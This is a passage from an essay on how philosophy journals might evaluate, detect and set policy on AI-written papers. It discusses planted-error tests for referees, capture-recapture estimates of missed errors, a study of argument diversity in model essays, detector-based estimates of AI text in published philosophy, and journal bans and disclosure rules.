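Looking for objections is a separate job from deciding whether to publish. An editor could ask two specialists to write down the strongest objection to each premise before either sees the other's list. The hundreds of comments on Goldstein's account are a poor substitute because many are about whether anyone should write this way. If a specialist brings up the coin that Ann doesn't toss and the model repairs the premise, the evaluator has to repeat the third and fourth steps for the new version.

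The literature search has to look for the same idea in different words, since an argument about a coin may have first appeared as one about a die. Searchers can test their method on ten published arguments that somebody has restated. Suppose a method finds 70% of the originals, and half of all claims like the one under review have been published before. If it then finds nothing, the chance that the claim is old after all is

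$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5} \approx 0.23.$$

Goldstein presumably knew the literature around the thesis he supplied. His knowledge is a weaker safeguard for the arguments Claude contributed, because a model can paraphrase a published argument without citing it, and the person approving the draft may not recognise it.

The last step is to replace the overall grade with a list of findings. In the example, there are four: the argument fails if it is about separate facts, the repaired version is valid, two of its premises remain disputed, and the coin objection is thirty years old. A compatibilist and her opponent could both accept this list, even though they disagree about whether determinism rules out free will. A similar list for Goldstein's article would show readers which of its claims are new and which depend on intuition. Several people should judge separately whether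 the claims are important.

### Measuring the referees

All seven steps depend on how good the evaluators are, and editors can measure part of that. They could take papers that specialists have carefully checked, insert known errors, and send them out among the real submissions. Referees should know that some papers are tests, but not which ones. The errors should resemble those that matter in real papers, such as a word that changes meaning between premises, an inference that needs an unstated assumption, or a quotation cut so that it supports the wrong side. Some test papers should contain no planted errors, to distinguish referees who can find errors from those who object to everything.

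Suppose the controls contain 20 errors and a referee catches 12, or 60%. With so few errors, her true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. Pooling results over many papers would narrow the range. That takes years with human referees, who are unpaid and read slowly. A model can read hundreds of controls in an afternoon, but the test is valid only if none of them was in its training data.

Editors can also estimate how many errors referees have missed in a real paper, where nobody knows the total. Say one referee finds 6 errors, a second finds 5, and 3 of these are the same. The second referee found 3 of the first one's 6, which suggests that she finds about half of what is there. If her 5 errors are half the total, there are 10. In general, if the referees find $n_1$ and $n_2$ errors and share $m$, the estimate is

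$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{6 \times 5}{3} = 10.$$

Between them they have seen $6 + 5 - 3 = 8$, so about two are still undiscovered. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them, and checking how many in the next catch are marked.

The method assumes that one referee is no more likely to find an error the other found than one the other missed. Real referees have had similar training, so they tend to notice the same obvious mistakes and overlook the same subtle ones. Suppose the paper contains 20 errors, 10 that either referee could notice and 10 that neither would. The referees could still find 6 and 5 errors, with 3 found by both, and the method would still estimate a total of 10.

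The editor can use the planted errors to measure this problem. Suppose the second referee catches 10 of the 20 planted errors, including 9 of the 12 that the first referee caught. The formula then gives $12 \times 10 / 9 \approx 13$, which is too low because the editor planted 20. Together the two referees caught 13 of the 20, or 65%. If they also caught 65% of the paper's real errors, the 8 they found suggest a total of about $8/0.65 \approx 12$, not 10. Even this figure will be too low if real errors are harder to spot than planted ones.

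Other faults push the estimate up. A logician and a Kant scholar look for different mistakes, so their lists will overlap little, which makes the estimate large. False alarms also raise it. If one error on each referee's list is a false alarm, and neither is shared, removing them lowers the estimate from 10 to $5 \times 4/3 \approx 7$. Small counts also make the estimate unstable. With 2 shared errors instead of 3 it would be 15, and with 4 it would be 7.5. An editor should therefore use the estimate to decide whether to send a paper to a third referee, but shouldn't print the estimate.

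Goldstein's drafts would have suited this method well. If a second philosopher had also searched a draft for errors before Goldstein corrected it, comparing their lists would have given a rough idea of how many errors both had missed. Authors who work with models could make such comparisons possible by keeping their uncorrected drafts.

### Models as referees

Some referees already let a model write their reports. Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found LLMs had written 7% to 17% of the sentences in reviews of computer science papers. It also describes a suspected case in philosophy, in which a PhD student in the United States received two reports on a rejected paper. One was detailed, fairly positive and in favour of substantial revisions. The student appreciated both at first. A model can easily write a long, friendly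 report, and an author can't tell from its length whether the referee would have noticed a planted error.

Models may still be better than tired people at some of the work. Matthew Braham, a commenter on Daily Nous, had Claude mark one question on 49 ethics exams and decided that it had outperformed him. He had missed things, been lenient at some times and harsh at others, and favoured neat handwriting. But the answers were only about 30 words long, and Claude marked them against reference answers drawn from his lectures. A referee has no reference answer for an original article. Models also differ in ability, and only a specialised system caught the error in the number theory proof, so an editor would need to test the particular model she planned to use.

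A referee also has to recognise a good idea that few people have had, and there is evidence of a bias here. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and models answer the same contested questions. The essays by people were 1,039 from 195 New York Times debates and 448 longer ones from 61 Boston Review forums. Five models from different companies wrote 23,381 essays on the same topics. Another model extracted each essay's main argument and judged which arguments substantially overlapped.

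An argument counted as unique if no other in its group overlapped with it. Larger groups make overlap more likely, so the researchers calculated how often an argument would be unique in samples of equal size. If a group has $g$ arguments and one of them overlaps with $d$ others, the chance that a sample of $m$ arguments containing it includes none of those others is

$$\binom{g-1-d}{m-1} \Big/ \binom{g-1}{m-1}.$$

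For example, an argument that overlaps with two others in a group of nine would look unique in about 21% of samples of five. Averaged over all arguments, the results were:

| Unique within a debate | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, New York Times | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, Boston Review | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Supporting arguments for the same main argument, New York Times | 41.0% | 9.1% |

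When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models wrote in favor of keeping the hygiene that prevents disease and giving up the anxious pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued something similar. Of the other seven, one wrote about religious purification and another about how ideas of hygiene differ between cultures. The models also took a strong position in 63% of essays, compared with 76% for people.

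The contrast is probably smaller among philosophers. Newspaper editors choose contributors who will disagree with one another, so the human essays were more varied than essays by randomly chosen authors would have been. Repetition is not in itself an error, since many people make the same argument when it is good. But Kim and colleagues also report that evaluators designed to capture human preferences favoured both the common arguments and the models' essays. If model referees do the same, they will tend to approve papers with the arguments that models usually produce. Journals that relied on them could publish many versions of the same few papers.

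In the study, asking a model for a varied set of essays helped, but a typical model still produced only about half of the distinct main arguments that people had made. The five models together produced 74%, including 98% of the arguments that several people had made but only 68% of those that one person had made. An editor could therefore collect the familiar objections from several models and leave specialists to look for unusual ones. A model could also do a first sort of the objections, because the one that compared arguments in the study agreed with human annotators 93% of the time about whether two arguments substantially overlapped. It agreed with them only 63% to 69% of the time about the exact degree of overlap.

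### Whether a human author counts in an article's favour

Before anyone spends days on these steps, somebody has to decide that an article is worth the effort. The argument that expert authorship is itself evidence comes from Eric Schwitzgebel, who also ran the Dennett experiment. He published it on his blog, and Daily Nous reprinted much of it. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Readers can't assess every text on its merits, because they have limited time and limited expertise.
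2. An expert's own wording reflects more sensitivity to the subject than a model's wording does, even if the expert has read and approved what the model wrote.
3. So an expert's having written a text is some evidence that it deserves attention.
4. So philosophy journals should reject AI-written submissions.

Schwitzgebel gives two reasons for the part of premise 2 about approval. First, people reading a finished sentence easily accept a word that is only approximately right, whereas a writer has to choose the word. Second, experts don't know everything that influences their own choice of words, so they can't check a model's text for all of those influences. These reasons apply to Goldstein, who edited some of Claude's writing and approved the rest. Schwitzgebel grants that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, and he doesn't reject all use of LLMs in writing.

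One commenter questioned premise 2, at least as a general claim that human experts think better than models. The three-year study in which raters scored GPT-4.5 above professors slightly supports him. If later models consistently do better on planted errors and objections, the premise will be false and the argument will favour machine-written papers.

Most of the replies concern the step from 3 to 4. Dale Miller argued that human authorship is useful evidence about an unknown paper on the internet, but matters much less once *Ethics* has published it. A commenter calling himself Grumpy Logician answered that papers vary greatly in quality even in top journals, and that the author has usually thought longer about the topic than any referee. They disagree about how reliably peer review picks out good papers. Suppose 1 in 5 papers by experts deserves close attention, compared with 1 in 20 by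 models. If acceptance multiplies the odds by 20, the probability that an accepted paper deserves attention is 83% if an expert wrote it and 51% if a model did. If acceptance multiplies the odds by 200, the figures are 98% and 91%. So if peer review is merely decent, authorship still matters a lot after acceptance, as Grumpy Logician claims, and Miller is right only if peer review is extremely good.

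If fluent prose makes referees accept more bad papers, using AI makes publication itself weaker evidence, though another commenter saw no reason why it should.

Braham asked whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be unworthy of reading just because an AI had found it, and then asked the same about "a convincing answer" to the hard problem of consciousness, the question of why there is any experience at all. An AI did find such a proof a few months later, and readers could trust it because a proof assistant's kernel had checked it. No such check exists for an answer to the hard problem, so evidence about the author is more useful to readers in that case.

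Patrick Lin defended a more modest version. He has too much to read, so he skips anything written with AI, partly because someone with a model can produce arguments faster than anyone can answer them. In another reply, a commenter says he used to assume that a difficult passage would make sense if he worked at it, since somebody had meant something by it. With a passage by Claude, he no longer knows whether it will. Premise 3 is most plausible for such passages, because a reader has to decide whether to continue before she can judge the argument. Once she has completed the seven steps, she has better evidence of the argument's quality than the author's name.

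Eli Alshanetsky agreed with Schwitzgebel that an expert's own words are valuable but thought journals couldn't enforce a rule requiring them. Plagiarism rules work because someone can find the copied source. AI text usually has no such source, so editors would have to rely on authors' promises and their own sense of what sounds human. Well-known authors would get the benefit of the doubt, which would damage anonymous review. Braham posted a test in which readers try to identify machine-written hotel reviews, and his colleagues scored between 53% and 66%. Another commenter scored 75% and pointed out that hotel reviews are short and formulaic, unlike philosophy papers.

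### How much machine-written text journals already publish

Software may now detect AI writing better than Alshanetsky feared. Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, used MELD, an open-source detector trained on texts of known origin. MELD turns each token into numbers that reflect the surrounding text, compares these with reference points for human writing and for different families of AI models, and produces a score. The user decides what score counts as AI-written.

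Noichl set that threshold separately for each source, using papers from 2021 and 2022. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so he treated those papers as human-written and accepted a false-positive rate of 1% on them. He collected 196 papers from *Philosophers' Imprint*, 372 from *Ergo*, and about 34,700 from two large archives. In his main chart, which covers 11,954 published papers, the share of text above the threshold rises to around 12% in 2026.

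The 12% figure is a share of text, so models could have produced all of 12% of the papers or a fifth of the text in 60% of them. The detector also responds to text that a person wrote and a model then polished or translated, which is why Daily Nous refers to "some AI assistance".

The result depends on the detector's error rates too. If it flags a share $s$ of the text, wrongly flags a share $f$ of human text and catches a share $d$ of AI text, the true share is

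$$\frac{s - f}{d - f}.$$

MELD's developers report a detection rate of $d = 0.997$ on their own test data, at a false positive rate of $f = 0.01$. With those rates, a flagged share of 12% implies a true share of about 11%. If the detector caught only 70% of text from the newest models, the true share would be about 16%. If false positives had risen to 4%, perhaps because people who read a lot of AI prose had begun to write like it, the true share would be about 8%. Both alternatives are hypothetical, but Noichl suspects that MELD is weaker on the most recent models. The archive service he used for most of the papers had only about a third of the 2026 records available.

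A drop in the share of articles flagged as AI-written is hard to interpret. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged about 20% of new Wikipedia articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15% or 16% in early 2026. Lebleu told IBTimes UK that the drop might be due to Wikipedia's new rules, or to models improving faster than the detectors.

Some errors that are acceptable in an estimate for a whole field would be unacceptable in a decision about one author. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a journal that screened 1,000 human-written submissions would wrongly flag about ten. Pangram claims a rate of one in 10,000, which would make such mistakes rare.

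### What journals have decided

Journals mostly rely on authors to disclose their use of AI. According to Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*, the journal *Ethics* announced in December 2025 that it would not consider submissions authored or co-authored by an AI, because AI tools can't take responsibility. Authors must disclose which tools they used and how. The journal considers it plagiarism to use a model's sentences, or even a list of objections from a model, without disclosing it. The rule therefore applies to ideas as well as prose, although detectors can find only machine-written prose.

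Bloom reports that the philosopher N. Ángel Pinillos took *Ethics* to prefer content that people produced without AI help, and compared this to a medical journal rejecting a cure because an AI had found it. The comparison may be unfair to *Ethics*, since requiring disclosure of AI use suggests that the journal tolerates some of it. It fits a complete ban better, though a cure can be tested more directly than a philosophical argument.

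Authors who disclose that they used AI can lose readers who skip anything written with it. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* (2025) argues that philosophers' debates about AI have neglected the problems facing scholars who use it openly. Few researchers seem to disclose their use. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's argument cited a study of 75,000 papers, only 76 of which disclosed AI assistance. If most users stay silent, a strict policy mainly affects people like Goldstein, who told the editors what he had done.

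*Philosophy & Public Affairs* had no settled policy on AI-authored content when it published his article. Brennan said that the comments might help to shape one, and later in August the journal decided to prohibit such content. Seth Lazar, an associate editor, explained the decision in a statement that Daily Nous reprinted. He said that journals both spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers, and that there are many other ways to spread knowledge but few to identify talent.

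Bloom thinks students shouldn't use AI for their papers for a similar reason, since the purpose of those papers is to assess the students. Lazar's statement treats journal articles partly as assessments too. Articles do help determine which philosophers get jobs, so this reason justifies the ban even if machine-written articles are excellent. But the statement doesn't mention that, under the ban, few people would have a reason to read a correct argument by a model. The argument could still appear on a website, but no expert author or journal referee would vouch for it there.

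Journals could publish machine-written papers in a separate section that earns nobody a credential, and require a human sponsor to answer for the citations and reply to objections. Requiring a named sponsor would limit submissions, since people with a reputation to lose would hesitate to vouch for hundreds of papers.

Editors can compare such ideas in April 2027, when the Marc Sanders Foundation brings together the editors in chief of *Mind*, *Ethics*, the *Philosophical Review* and other journals at New York University. According to Weinberg, the foundation hopes for a coordinated response. One commenter under his announcement doubted that philosophers would coordinate. Another, Kenny Easwaran, doubted that a single response was desirable and hoped for a useful variety. A common rule would prevent editors from comparing policies. But if some journals accepted disclosed machine-written papers,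 others banned them, and both sent the same control papers to their referees, editors could find out which policy lets more errors through.
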